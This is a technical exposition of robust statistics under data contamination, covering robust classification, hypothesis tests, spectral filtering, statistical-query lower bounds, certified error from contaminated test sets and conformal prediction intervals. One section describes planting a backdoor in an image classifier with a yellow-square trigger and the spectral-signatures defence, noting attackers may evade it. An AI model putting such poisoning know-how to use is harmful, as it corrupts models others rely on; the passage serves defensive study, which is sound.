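The vote's average error is at most the second quantity minus the clean flags, so it is at most the average charge. Von Neumann's minimax theorem then guarantees a single randomised classifier that works for every candidate, up to an arbitrarily small error.

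### Finding the classifier efficiently

Blanc's proof shows that the classifier exists but provides only an exhaustive search for finding it. In September 2026, Klivans and colleagues replaced the search with an algorithm that reaches error ε + γ in polynomial time if it can call an oracle (a subroutine that the analysis assumes is available) for empirical risk minimisation.

The algorithm keeps a weighted collection of candidates and, in each round, classifies by a majority vote of random draws from it. It then calls the oracle to find a candidate against which recent classifiers have erred too much relative to its charge, and moves weight towards that candidate. Blanc's majority-vote argument shows that the weighted average error in each round is at most slightly above the weighted average charge. A standard guarantee for this kind of online optimisation extends the bound to every candidate,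 including the unknown true one, when errors and charges are averaged over many rounds. The final classifier picks a round at random and uses its majority vote.

The learner also needs a trusted sample of photographs, with or without labels, from the clean distribution. It uses this sample to estimate how often each detector flags clean photographs and how often a classifier disagrees with a candidate on them. At a 2% budget, this information lowers the best possible error from 3% to 2%. The guarantee fails if an attacker can also alter the trusted sample, or if the sample does not represent the clean data.

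Unlabelled photographs are usually cheap, but the theorem requires many of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the contaminated labelled file needs on the order of d/γ² rows, and the trusted unlabelled sample needs on the order of d/γ⁴. For γ = 10%, the trusted sample is about a hundred times as large as the labelled file, ignoring constants.

The algorithm does not require the value of ε, which appears only in the guarantee. Its running time is polynomial but far from practical, since the published version uses (300/γ)⁴ rounds, or 8.1 × 10¹⁷ for γ = 1%. Klivans and colleagues note that empirical risk minimisation is itself NP-hard in the worst case, even for linear classifiers.

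A second algorithm needs no oracle. It works when low-degree polynomials approximate the candidate functions well and the clean inputs follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian. For a linear classifier with Gaussian inputs, it reaches an error of ε + γ, whereas earlier efficient methods guaranteed 2ε at best. Its running time grows like the number of input coordinates raised to a power of order 1/γ², which is about 100 for γ = 10%.

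### No classifier is best under every model

Empirical risk minimisation is optimal for fixed answers under all of these models, so the choice of method does not depend on which model applies. Blanc proves that it does depend on the model when predictions can be randomised.

Suppose one photograph makes up 3% of the file, with two thirds of its copies labelled "lynx" and one third labelled "cat". If a malicious adversary with a 1% budget planted the "cat" labels, the true label is "lynx", and the classifier must answer "lynx" at least 75% of the time to reach the optimal error. If instead an adversary with a 2% budget changed labels from "cat" to "lynx", the true label is "cat", and the classifier may answer "lynx" at most two thirds of the time. No single probability of answering "lynx" meets both requirements.

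The seven-function classifier is a reasonable choice for someone who cannot decide between the models. It is optimal under malicious noise, and when only labels change, its error is at most 3ε/2, which is still better than the 2ε of fixed answers.

### Neural networks

These guarantees assume that the true function belongs to a class of limited VC dimension. A network that can fit every possible labelling of 50,000 photographs has, by definition, a VC dimension of at least 50,000. If the sample requirement is d/γ², where d is the VC dimension, then 50,000 rows and γ = 1% allow a d of only about 5, ignoring constants. The upper limits in the table are therefore uninformative for a network of that size. Such a network may still do well on clean photographs, but its VC dimension cannot explain why.

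The theorems also assume that every input has one correct label. If 3% of the photographs are too blurred for experts to agree on, no true function matches all the labels, and the disagreements use up part of the budget even without an attack. Gradient descent is also not guaranteed to find the network with the fewest errors in the class. A network that fits every row of the file has also learned the planted labels.

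The lower limits apply more widely. If two plausible labelling functions disagree on photographs with a total probability of 2ε, an adversary who can change labels can make the two functions indistinguishable. A classifier's errors against the two functions then add up to at least 2ε, so at least one of the errors is ε or more. This holds for any classifier, including a neural network, even if each disputed photograph is rare.

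All of these limits concern average error. If lynxes make up 1% of the clean photographs, a classifier that mislabels every lynx and nothing else has an error of 1%, which satisfies a guarantee of at most 2%. A low average error therefore gives no protection against an attack on rare inputs.

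## Choosing an estimator that comes near the limit

For measurements from a one-dimensional Gaussian, the median is hard to improve on, because with unlimited data its worst-case error equals the unavoidable error. But the median of skewed data differs from the mean even without contamination, and records with many coordinates have no single obvious median. The methods below handle such data. They differ greatly in how much the analyst must know beforehand and how long they take to run.

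### Huber's clipped likelihood-ratio test

The simplest task is to decide between two known distributions, P₀ and P₁, with densities p₀ and p₁. The ordinary likelihood-ratio test multiplies the ratios p₁(x)/p₀(x) over all rows and picks P₁ if the product exceeds a threshold. Huber's version does the same after clipping each ratio between a lower limit c and an upper limit C. According to Chen and colleagues, no test has a smaller worst-case error under Huber contamination.

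The limits c and C come from the adversary's best attacks. When P₀ is true, a Huber adversary gains most by adding rows where p₁/p₀ is highest, since those rows look most like draws from P₁. It raises the contaminated density there to (1 − ε)p₁/C, where C is the value at which this uses up the budget. When P₁ is true, the adversary adds rows where p₁/p₀ is lowest, and the budget determines c in the same way. Huber's test is the ordinary likelihood-ratio test between these two worst-case distributions.

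Two Gaussians with standard deviation 1 and a total variation distance of 0.2 have means 0.507 apart. At a budget of 5%, the limits are C = 1.47 and c = 0.68, so the test treats any reading more than 0.76 standard deviations from the midpoint between the means as if it were exactly 0.76 away. At a budget of 1%, this cutoff is about 1.5 standard deviations. As the budget approaches 16.7%, where the two Gaussians become indistinguishable, the cutoff shrinks towards zero and the test does little more than count the readings on each side of the midpoint.

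The drawback is that the analyst must supply ε to compute the limits, and the data do not reveal it.

### The Scheffé test

The Scheffé test chooses between P₀ and P₁ by counting the rows that fall in one event. Let A be the event that x falls where p₀ is higher than p₁. The probabilities of A under P₀ and P₁ differ by the total variation distance, and no event has a larger difference. The test, which does not use ε, computes the share of rows in A and picks the distribution whose probability for A is closer to that share.

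If TV(P₀, P₁) > 2ε, Chen and colleagues prove that the worst-case probabilities of the two possible mistakes add up to at most

4 · exp(−n(TV − 2ε)²/2).

The exponent follows from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. The test picks the wrong distribution only if the observed share moves by at least TV/2 from its clean value. Contamination can move it by at most ε, so random sampling error must account for the remaining TV/2 − ε. The inequality limits the probability of that to exp(−2n(TV/2 − ε)²). The argument also works for TV and strong contamination, since neither can move the share by more than ε.

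With TV = 0.2, ε = 0.05 and n = 2,000, the exponent is −2,000 × 0.1²/2 = −10, and the bound is 4e^(−10), or about 0.00018. For the two Gaussians above, A is the event "below the midpoint", which has probability 0.6 under P₀ and 0.4 under P₁. If P₀ is true, about 1,200 of the 2,000 clean rows fall in A. A TV adversary can lower the expected count to 1,100, but the test gives the wrong answer only if the observed count falls below 1,000, which is 4.5 standard deviations below 1,100.

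To choose between two nearby Gaussians, the Scheffé test counts the readings on each side of the midpoint and ignores how far each lies from it. On clean data, it therefore needs about 57% more readings than the likelihood-ratio test for the same error.

Chen and colleagues also compare the Scheffé method with an older robust test by Lucien Le Cam and Lucien Birgé. That test uses Hellinger distance, the square root of ∫(√p₀ − √p₁)². Contamination of ε can move a distribution by as much as √(2ε) in this distance, and the older guarantee requires the two candidates to be more than twice that far apart. The Gaussians in the example have a Hellinger distance of 0.25, so the older guarantee covers them only up to about 0.8% contamination, compared with 10% for the Scheffé guarantee.

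### From pairwise tests to an estimator

A tournament of Scheffé tests can estimate an unknown distribution. The analyst lists m candidates such that every possible clean distribution lies within distance δ of at least one of them. The analyst then runs the test on every pair of candidates and reports the one with the fewest losses.

To see why this works, let T be the candidate closest to the clean distribution, and call every candidate within η/4 of T a neighbour, including T itself. If η is more than 8(ε + δ) and the file is large enough, T loses only to other neighbours. A candidate more than η away from T loses to all the neighbours, T included. It therefore has at least one more loss than T and cannot win. Chen and colleagues bound the probability that the winner lies more than η + δ from the clean distribution by

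4m² · exp(−n(η/4 − 2(ε + δ))²/2).

This error is of the right order, but its constants are large. Suppose a Gaussian mean lies between −5 and 5, the file has 50,000 rows and the budget is 1%. With δ = 0.01, about 200 candidates are enough. The bound then guarantees, with 95% probability, a total variation distance of at most 0.27, so the estimated mean could be off by as much as 0.68. By comparison, the 95% interval around the median was ±0.041.

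Tournaments are more useful for targets that have no median, such as an entire density curve. Chen and colleagues measure error by the area between the true and estimated curves. They show that for densities with bounded slope, contamination does not change the order of this error until the number of bad rows exceeds about n^(2/3). In a dataset of 50,000 rows, that threshold is about 1,357, compared with 224 for a Gaussian mean.

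The number of candidates is the main obstacle. With 200 values for each of ten coordinates, there would be about 10²³ of them.

### Resilience and the midpoint argument

Minimum-distance estimation replaces the pairwise tests with a single search. It picks the distribution closest to the data from a set of plausible clean distributions and reports that distribution's mean. The modulus of continuity bounds the error, so keeping the bound small requires a set in which distributions that are close together have similar means.

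A condition called resilience ensures this. A distribution is resilient if deleting any share of it, up to some level, moves its mean by at most ρ. The condition limits only the effect of deleting data, but Zhu and colleagues show that this is enough even when data is also added.

Suppose P₁ and P₂ are within 2ε of each other, and both are resilient to deletions of up to 2ε. As with subtractive contamination, rescaling the region under both densities to area 1 gives a midpoint distribution, R, which results from deleting at most 2ε of the mass of either P₁ or P₂. By resilience, the mean of R is within ρ of the means of both P₁ and P₂, so those two means are at most 2ρ apart.

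With unlimited data, an analyst can therefore report the mean of any resilient distribution within ε of the contaminated one and be wrong by at most 2ρ. When ε is 1%, deleting 2% of a standard Gaussian moves its mean by at most 0.049, so the error is at most 0.099. If the analyst knows only that the variance is at most 1, deleting 2% can move the mean by as much as 0.143, and the bound rises to 0.286.

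Some condition of this kind is necessary. *Introduction to Robust Statistics* points out that the two-point argument applies to a distribution and a version of it with 2ε of its probability mass deleted. If either could be the clean distribution, no method can guarantee an error below half the gap between their means.

In one dimension, a truncated mean achieves a similar guarantee without any search. The analyst discards slightly more than a share ε of the rows at each end and averages the rest. Suppose the clean data are waiting times with an exponential distribution and a mean of 1. Their median is 0.69, so using it to estimate the mean gives an error of 0.31 even without contamination. With 50,000 rows and a contamination budget of 1%, discarding 1.7% of the rows at each end keeps the truncated mean's error below about 0.12 with 95% probability.

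For Gaussian tails, resilience gives an error of order ε√ln(1/ε), slightly worse than the median's order ε. The median's smaller error relies on the Gaussian's symmetry, whereas resilience depends only on the tails.

### Making the search work on a finite file

Every continuous distribution is at total variation distance 1 from the empirical distribution of a finite dataset, so searching for the closest one is meaningless. Zhu and colleagues solve this problem in two ways.

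One solution uses the threshold-event distance from the discussion of budgets, which compares only the probabilities of events such as "the value is at least t". The midpoint argument then fails, because two distributions can be close in this distance without overlapping. Zhu and colleagues replace that argument with a "mean cross" lemma. Suppose the threshold probabilities of P and Q differ by at most τ, and P has the higher mean. If we delete the top τ of P and the bottom τ of Q, what remains of P is no more likely than what remains of Q to exceed any given value, so its mean is no higher. Each deletion moves a mean by at most ρ, so the original means are at most 2ρ apart. In many dimensions, the same argument applies along the line that joins the two means.

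For 50,000 one-dimensional measurements and a contamination budget of 1%, τ is 2 × (1% + 0.6%) = 3.2%, where the 0.6% allows for sampling error. The estimation error is then at most 0.15 for a Gaussian and 0.36 for a distribution with variance at most 1.

The other solution is to search among finite files instead of continuous distributions. Under strong contamination, the clean and contaminated files share all but a fraction ε of their rows, so their distance is at most ε. The analyst can look for a nearby file whose variance is bounded in every direction. If the clean distribution has identity covariance (variance 1 in every direction) and a bounded k-th moment, Zhu and colleagues prove that the error is of order ε^(1−1/k) + √(d log d/n). For k = 4 and ε = 0.01, the first term is 0.032, well below the 0.1 expected from bounded variance alone.

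Neither search is easy. The threshold-event distance changes only in jumps, as a threshold passes each row, so it provides no useful gradient for gradient descent. *Robust Estimation for Nonparametric Families via Generative Adversarial Networks* (Zhu, Jiao and Jordan, 2022) replaces the jumps with smooth curves. One part of the system proposes a distribution, and a neural network searches for the direction and threshold that best distinguish it from the data. The method adds an error of order τ ln(1/τ), and its guarantee holds only if training finds the true optimum.

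The search among files may have to consider every subset of (1 − ε)n rows. Other classical solutions, such as the Tukey median, also take too long. The Tukey median is the point that maximizes the smallest share of rows in any half-space containing it. The University of Washington's *Robust mean estimation in high dimensions* (2025) proves that, for a Gaussian with unlimited data and a 1% budget of strong contamination, the median's error is at most 0.075 in any number of dimensions. But computing the median for an arbitrary set of points is NP-hard.

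Even checking that a given file is resilient can be hard. The same notes cite a proof that certifying a bound much better than √ε is NP-hard under the small-set expansion hypothesis, a conjecture about the difficulty of finding small, poorly connected groups in a network. These hardness results concern arbitrary sets of points, but most rows of a contaminated Gaussian file are still Gaussian, and efficient algorithms can use that.

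### The spectral filter

Removing the rows farthest from the centre works poorly as a defence in high dimensions. A draw from a Gaussian with d coordinates and identity covariance lies about √d from the mean. With 1,000 coordinates, that is 31.6 standard deviations, give or take 0.7. An adversary can place 500 of 50,000 rows at this distance, all in the same direction. These rows are no farther out than typical clean rows, but they shift the mean by 0.01 × 31.6 = 0.32. In general, the error is of order ε√d. Taking the median of each coordinate separately also gives an error of this order, since an error of 0.0127 in each of 1,000 coordinates amounts to a distance of 0.40.

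The planted rows are easy to find if one looks at variance instead of distance. Along their common direction, the variance of the file is about 10.9, compared with 1 for clean data. The spectral filter, which Hopkins and colleagues describe, uses this in a loop:

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the remaining rows, and find the direction in which their variance is largest.
2. If that variance is no larger than clean data could produce, report the mean and stop.
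3. Otherwise, project the rows onto that direction, remove those that lie far from the mean along it, and return to step 1.

In the example, the planted rows lie about 31 standard deviations from the file's mean along the direction the loop finds, while almost no clean row lies more than 6 away. One round removes all the planted rows and almost nothing else. In the next round, the largest variance is about 1.3, which is normal for a clean file of this size, so the loop stops.

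An adversary can also spread the planted rows over several directions or place them closer to the clean ones. The filter may then remove some clean rows, but not too many, because clean rows contribute only about 1 to the variance in any direction and so planted rows must cause most of any large excess. Hopkins and colleagues explain that, up to a constant factor, each round removes at least as many planted rows as clean ones, and that the loop ends within order 1/ε rounds.

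Stopping is safe even if some planted rows remain. The remaining rows and the clean rows both have bounded variance in every direction, so both sets are resilient. Because the sets differ in only a share of order ε of their rows, the resilience argument implies that their means are close.

How close the estimator comes to the limit depends on the threshold in step 2. Planted rows at a distance s along one direction shift the mean by εs and add about εs² to the variance, so the shift is about √(ε × excess variance). At a budget of 1%, an allowed excess of 1 permits a shift of 0.1, which is the √ε rate for data with bounded variance. If the clean data are Gaussian with a known covariance, the analyst can lower the allowed excess to about ε ln(1/ε), or 0.046, which reduces the shift to 0.021. Detecting so small an excess above sampling noise takes roughly 1,900 rows per coordinate, so a file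 of 50,000 rows would be enough for about 26 coordinates.

Checking variances cannot do much better than this. *Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) gives an example in which a fraction ε of a standard Gaussian's probability mass moves to the value √ln(1/ε). When ε is 1%, that value is 2.15. The mean shifts by 0.021, but the variance rises only to 1.036, so the contaminated data pass the check.

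### What efficient methods can reach

The first efficient estimators whose error does not grow with the dimension appeared in 2016. That year, *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability* gave an estimator for a Gaussian mean with known covariance whose error is of order ε√ln(1/ε), even when the adversary can replace rows. With unlimited computing time, the smallest achievable error is of order ε. Whether an efficient algorithm can remove the logarithmic factor appears to depend on whether the adversary can delete data.

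*Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) studies this question for TV contamination. Its result covers statistical-query algorithms, which have no access to individual rows. Instead, each query returns the average of a chosen bounded function over the distribution, with limited precision. Many standard techniques fit this description, including the spectral filter. The paper proves that any such algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or extremely precise answers to improve on ε√ln(1/ε) by any fixed power of the logarithm. In either case, the resources required grow faster than any polynomial in d and 1/ε.

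The proof does not assume P ≠ NP or any other unproved conjecture, but it covers only algorithms in the query model. It is therefore strong evidence against an efficient algorithm, though it does not rule out one that uses individual rows in some other way.

In the hard examples, the contamination lies along one unknown direction, and the data are exactly Gaussian in every other direction. Along the hidden direction, the first m moments (the averages of x, x², x³ and so on) also match those of a standard Gaussian, although the clean mean is different. Checking means and variances therefore doesn't reveal the contamination, and neither does projecting onto random directions. An algorithm has to examine moments of order m + 1. Data with d coordinates have about d^(m+1) of these, or 10¹² when d = 1,000 and m = 3. Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that does this and reaches an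 error of order ε, in a time that grows like d raised to a power of order √ln(1/ε).

A Huber adversary cannot match the moments as well as a TV adversary can. If planted rows make up 1% of a file and shift its mean by 0.02, they must lie two standard deviations from the clean mean on average, which raises the variance in that direction to at least 1.03. A TV adversary with a little more budget can hide the excess by moving the outermost 0.3% of the clean values to the centre. A Huber adversary cannot move clean values, so if the file's variance in some direction is at most 1, the contamination has shifted the mean in that direction by no more than about ε.

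*Robustly Learning a Gaussian* gives an algorithm that uses this advantage. A filter that checks one direction at a time cannot safely remove moderately distant rows, because many clean rows are equally far out. But a clean row is seldom far out in many perpendicular directions at once. By checking on the order of ln(1/ε) directions together, the algorithm confines the excess variance to a space with about that many dimensions. It then takes the median along a dense set of directions in this space and finds a point consistent with all the medians. The running time of this step grows exponentially with the dimension, but the space is small enough to make it feasible. The final error is about 1.77ε, compared with an unavoidable 1.25ε.

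This algorithm works in what *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* calls the "strong contamination model", but the adversary there can only add rows after seeing the clean ones, not replace any. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Gaussians with Huber Contamination* (Diakonikolas, 2023) presents a faster algorithm that also reaches error of order ε. It needs about d/ε² rows, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is almost linear in the size of the data.

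Hopkins and colleagues state that an efficient algorithm reaches order ε even when the adversary can replace rows. The research papers support this rate for adversaries who can only add rows. For TV contamination, they support it only if "efficient" includes the slower algorithm of Diakonikolas and colleagues, whose running time is polynomial in d when ε is fixed. The difference in rate is a factor of √ln(1/ε), which is small in practice. It is 2.1 at a budget of 1% and 3.7 at one in a million, so constant factors may matter more.

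Other problems have larger gaps, even under Huber contamination. Suppose at most k of the d coordinates of a Gaussian mean are nonzero. For a fixed accuracy and a small constant budget, about k ln d rows are enough if computing time is unlimited, but the efficient algorithms that Diakonikolas and colleagues discuss need about k² ln d. Their lower bounds indicate that statistical-query algorithms cannot do much better. With 100 nonzero coordinates out of 100,000, an efficient algorithm would need about 100 times as much data.

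The table compares the methods. Unless otherwise noted, "error" means the error in the estimated mean that remains with unlimited data.

| Method | What it requires | Error due to contamination | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipped likelihood-ratio test | Two known distributions, Huber contamination and ε | Smallest possible probability of a wrong choice | One pass over the file |
| Scheffé test | Two known distributions more than 2ε apart | Probability of a wrong choice falls to zero | One pass over the file |
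| Scheffé tournament | A list of m candidates | Order ε in total variation distance | About m² tests, with m usually exponential in d |
| Tukey median | Gaussian data | Order ε | NP-hard for arbitrary points |
| Minimum distance with resilience | A mean that is stable under deletion | Order √ε for bounded variance, ε√ln(1/ε) for Gaussian tails | No efficient search in general |
| Spectral filter, loose threshold | A bound on the variance, and ε | Order √ε | Polynomial |
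| Spectral filter, strict threshold | Gaussian data with known covariance, and ε | Order ε√ln(1/ε) | Polynomial |
| Filter over several directions | Gaussian data with known covariance, Huber contamination and ε | Order ε | Almost linear |

For one-dimensional data, the median or the truncated mean is usually enough. For data with many coordinates, the spectral filter is a natural first choice. Its loose threshold is safer if the analyst cannot confirm that the distribution is Gaussian.

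### Filtering the representations of a neural network

Photographs are not Gaussian, and the average of their pixels is of little interest. Filtering can instead be applied to their representations, the lists of numbers that a trained network's later layers compute for each photograph. Photographs with similar content tend to have similar representations.

Suppose an attacker tries to plant a backdoor by adding a small yellow square to 500 photographs of lynxes and labelling them "cat", so that the network later classifies any animal with a yellow square as a cat. If the network represents the planted photographs differently from real cats, the representations differ in a common direction. A defence called spectral signatures finds the directions in which the representations vary most and flags the examples that lie unusually far out along them. The developer can then remove the flagged examples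 and retrain the network.

The filter's guarantee does not hold here, because it assumes that the clean rows have bounded variance in coordinates the adversary cannot influence, and the network learned its coordinates from the contaminated file. The planted photographs are still only 1% of the examples, but they can affect the representations of the other 99%. Hopkins and colleagues warn that an attacker may distort the representation until clean and poisoned examples are no longer geometrically distinguishable. They describe defending against such attacks as an open problem.

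A developer could compute the representations with a separate network trained only on trusted data, which the attacker cannot influence. But that network may never have learned to represent the yellow square, in which case the planted photographs would look like ordinary lynxes with the wrong label.

Even with fixed coordinates, the guarantee covers only the mean. The filter may leave planted rows in the file if they barely move the average representation, and those rows may still be enough to train the backdoor into the network. Guarantees about individual predictions require a different defence, which limits how much any small group of training examples can change a prediction.

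## Certifying average performance from contaminated test data

A developer who can't tell whether a backdoor survived filtering can still easily measure the finished classifier's error rate on held-out photographs. But these test photographs often come from the same sources as the training photographs, so they may be contaminated too. Suppose the classifier gets 300 of 10,000 held-out photographs wrong, a measured error of 3%, and the contamination budget is 1%. The developer wants to know how high the error on the clean distribution could be.

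### From measured error to clean error

Give each example a loss between 0 and 1, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Under the best coupling of P and P', a clean example and its contaminated partner differ with probability at most ε. Their losses are equal when the examples are the same and differ by at most 1 otherwise, so the average losses satisfy

|E_P[loss] − E_P'[loss]| ≤ TV(P, P') ≤ ε.

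If the loss ranges from 0 to M, the limit is Mε. In the example, the clean error lies between 2% and 4%. It reaches 4% if the adversary replaced 100 photographs that the classifier gets wrong with 100 that it gets right.

A Huber adversary cannot remove the difficult photographs. The measured error is then (1 − ε) times the clean error plus ε times the error on the planted examples. The second term cannot be negative, so

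clean error ≤ measured error / (1 − ε).

At worst, the classifier gets all 100 planted photographs right and its 300 mistakes are all among the 9,900 genuine ones, for an error rate of 3.03% on genuine photographs. A subtractive adversary may have deleted a share ε of the clean distribution on which the classifier is always wrong.

| Contamination model | Highest clean error, for measured error m | m = 3%, ε = 1% | m = 0.1%, ε = 1% |
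|---|---|---|---|
| Huber | m/(1 − ε) | 3.03% | 0.101% |
| Subtractive | (1 − ε)m + ε | 3.97% | 1.10% |
| TV | m + ε | 4.00% | 1.10% |

The choice of contamination model matters most for accurate classifiers. If the measured error is 0.1%, ruling out deletion lowers the certified error by a factor of almost 11.

These figures do not include sampling error. With 300 mistakes in 10,000 independent draws, an exact binomial calculation puts the error under P' below 3.30% with 95% confidence. The certificates then become 3.33% under Huber contamination and 4.30% under TV contamination. More test photographs would reduce only the sampling error. A test set of about 700 photographs verified to be clean would also certify 4.3% if the classifier got 3% of them wrong, so checking a small test set may take less work than collecting a large one.

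### The exact worst case

The limit of ε cannot be improved for a classifier that gets at least a share ε of the test distribution right, because the adversary could have replaced correct answers with mistakes or mistakes with correct answers. For losses that take intermediate values, the exact worst case is slightly lower. *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024), a survey, gives the largest average loss within distance ε of a distribution as

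ε × (highest possible loss) + (1 − ε) × (average loss over the worst share 1 − ε of outcomes).

Moving the share ε of probability with the lowest loss to the outcome with the highest loss gives the worst average. One sentence in the survey describes the moved outcomes as having high loss, but the proof moves those with low loss. If a model assigns probability ½ to each of two classes, and its loss is the probability it gave to the wrong class, then every example has a loss of 0.5. At ε = 1%, the worst average is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.505, which is below the basic certificate's bound of 0.51.

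The formula also shows why a loss without an upper limit has no finite certificate under TV contamination. Suppose a model predicts house prices and its loss is the squared error. The adversary may have deleted the 1% of houses on which the model does worst. If the squared error on those houses is B, they contribute 0.01B to the clean average, and nothing in the test data limits B. A smaller positive budget does not help, because B can be proportionally larger.

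One remedy is to cap the loss at some value M, but the certificate then covers only the capped loss. Another is to assume that every outcome with positive clean probability also has positive probability under P'. The survey shows that the highest loss under P' then replaces the highest possible loss. An adversary who deletes a whole category of houses violates this assumption. Under Huber contamination, neither remedy is needed for a finite bound on the distributions' averages, because dividing by 1 − ε works for any non-negative loss with a finite average. Estimating that average from a finite test set still requires some control over the tail of the loss.

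Distributionally robust optimisation uses this worst case to choose a model. It picks the model with the smallest worst-case average loss over all distributions within some distance of the data. For classification error and a TV limit, the worst case is the measured error plus ε for every classifier, up to a maximum of 100%, so the classifier with the lowest measured error is still chosen. With graded losses the choice can change, because the formula leaves out the examples on which a model does best.

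Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish the two fields by whether the data change before or after the model is chosen. Distributionally robust optimisation prepares for a later change, such as new cameras at deployment, so it assumes the worst case. Robust statistics aims to undo earlier contamination, using methods such as the median and the spectral filter. The TV certificate covers both situations because the distance is symmetric. If the test distribution is within 1% of the clean one in TV distance, and the deployment distribution is within 2% of the clean one, a measured error of 3% certifies that the deployment error is at most 6%, before allowing for sampling error.

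The survey also covers data in which every example may be slightly off and a few may be arbitrarily wrong. Its Lévy–Prokhorov limit allows a share r of the probability to move anywhere and the rest to move by at most a distance r. The worst-case formula is the same, with ε = r, except that it uses the highest loss within distance r of each example instead of the example's own loss. For images, that highest loss is difficult to compute.

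### Certificates that use the variance of the loss

Other certificates replace total variation distance with Hellinger distance, which can give a tighter limit when a shift changes the probabilities of many outcomes slightly. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, divide the version used for the Le Cam and Birgé test by √2, so that it ranges from 0 to 1. For a loss between 0 and M with mean E and variance V, they prove that the mean loss under any distribution within Hellinger distance ρ is at most

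E + 2ρ(1 − ρ²)√(2 − ρ²) · √V + ρ²(2 − ρ²) · (M − E − V/(M − E)),

provided that ρ is not too large. Their proof treats the square roots of the two densities as vectors of length 1, so that the Hellinger distance fixes the angle between them. Geometry then limits how much the average loss can differ between the two distributions. Only the mean and variance of the loss enter the formula, so the model can be a black box.

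For classification error, the formula for the certified error simplifies to sin²(φ + θ), where φ is the angle whose sine is the square root of the measured error and θ is the angle whose cosine is 1 − ρ². With a measured error of 3%, φ is about 10 degrees. The table compares this certified error with the TV certificate for three changes, each with a total variation distance of 1%.

| Change in the data | Hellinger distance | Hellinger certificate | TV certificate |
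|---|---|---|---|
| A Gaussian input shifts by 0.025 standard deviations | 0.009 | 3.4% | 4% |
| The adversary adds 1% of outcomes that never occur in clean data | 0.071 | 7.3% | 4% |
| The adversary replaces 1% of outcomes with ones that never occur in clean data | 0.1 | 9.6% | 4% |

Hellinger distance is thus better suited to gradual drift than to a test set with some planted rows. Someone who knows only that the total variation distance is at most 1% must allow for the case in the table's last row, where the Hellinger certificate is more than twice as high.

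Weber and colleagues tested finite-sample versions of their certificates, which hold with 99% probability, on large networks, including an image classifier for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They also generated 100,000 random changes in class frequencies for an image dataset and a set of reviews. The certified bounds held but were clearly higher than the actual errors. The certificate was quite tight in another test, where a classifier learned to recognise groups of handwritten digits by their colour and the researchers then mixed in digits with the colours swapped. If a classifier relies entirely on colour, its error equals the share of swapped digits, and both the Hellinger and TV formulas give that same value when the original error is zero.

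The practical difficulty is choosing ρ. Weber and colleagues call estimating the Hellinger distance from data largely an open problem. A TV budget, by contrast, follows directly from a count of suspect rows. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) compares the Hellinger certificate with a new bound for recurrent networks. To compute the distance, the researchers first had to approximate the distribution of their energy data with a mixture of Gaussians. *C-RAG* (2024) applies the Hellinger formula to language models that look up documents before answering, again using only the mean and variance of a bounded loss.

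Another kind of certificate multiplies a Wasserstein distance by a bound on how fast the loss changes with the input. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) computes this bound from a network's parameters. Its guarantee assumes that the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, so it does not cover mislabelled test data.

### Prediction intervals from contaminated data

Conformal prediction turns a model's single prediction into a range or set that contains the correct answer with a chosen probability, 1 − α. In the split version, the developer trains a model, then measures its errors on n separate calibration examples. For numerical predictions, the interval extends on either side of the prediction by the k-th smallest absolute error, where k is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up. With 999 calibration examples and α = 10%, that is the 900th smallest error. If a new example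 comes from the same distribution as the calibration examples, its error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks, so the interval contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. This holds even if the model is very inaccurate, but the intervals are then wide.

If the calibration data come from P', the coverage guarantee holds for new examples from P', but the user wants it for clean ones. The loss is 1 when the interval misses the true value and 0 otherwise, so the bounded-loss certificate applies. Clean coverage is therefore at least 1 − α − ε, which is 89% when α is 10% and the contamination budget ε is 1%. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) uses the same inequality for shifts between calibration and deployment.

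Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, prove a more general result in which each calibration example may have its own distribution. They compare the dataset with a copy in which the new example is swapped with a calibration example. If the examples are independent and each calibration distribution is within ε of the clean one, the swap changes two positions, so coverage falls by at most 2ε. With ε = 0.01, guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 88%. Their method also lets the developer give suspect examples less weight, provided the weights do not depend on the data.

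Barber and colleagues show that, under Huber contamination, an interval misses the correct answer with probability at most α/(1 − ε). This is the earlier formula for clean error, with α in place of the measured error. For a 99% interval and a contamination budget of 1%, the bound is 1.01%, compared with 2% from the bounded-loss certificate. The developer can restore the original guarantee by calibrating at α(1 − ε). With the same budget and a target miss rate of 10%, that means calibrating at 9.9%.

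These limits do not depend on the distribution of the planted data. *Split Conformal Prediction under Data Contamination* (Clarkson, Xu and colleagues, 2024) replaces ε with ε times the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the clean and planted errors (the threshold distance from the discussion of budgets). If the clean errors are Gaussian and the planted ones are Gaussian with twice the standard deviation, this distance is 0.32, so 10% contamination can lower coverage by at most 3.2 percentage points. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) makes the same substitution when the calibration examples have different distributions, and its limits are generally tighter than Barber and colleagues' bound.

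Coverage does not fall in this example. Clarkson and colleagues prove that if planted errors tend to be larger than clean ones, the intervals become wider and still cover at least 1 − α of clean examples. An attacker who wants to make a model look more reliable than it is would therefore do better to plant examples that the model predicts well. In classification, they found that ordinary conformal prediction covered considerably more than the target on a dataset with real annotation mistakes. Their adjusted method reduced the excess and gave smaller sets of labels.

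Wide intervals can satisfy a coverage guarantee and still be useless. *Split Conformal Interval Length under Huber Contamination* (Zhang, Zhang and He, October 2026) derives how much contamination can change their length. Contaminating the calibration data has the largest effect when the planted errors are so large that the interval has to reach further into the clean tail. Planting errors of zero shortens it the most. The table applies the paper's formulas to 90% intervals with Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1 and unlimited data.

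| Contaminated share of calibration data | Shortest half-width | Longest half-width |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.645 | 1.645 |
| 1% | 1.640 | 1.691 |
| 5% | 1.620 | 1.938 |
| 9% | 1.599 | 2.543 |
| 9.9% | 1.594 | 3.261 |
| 10% | 1.593 | No limit |

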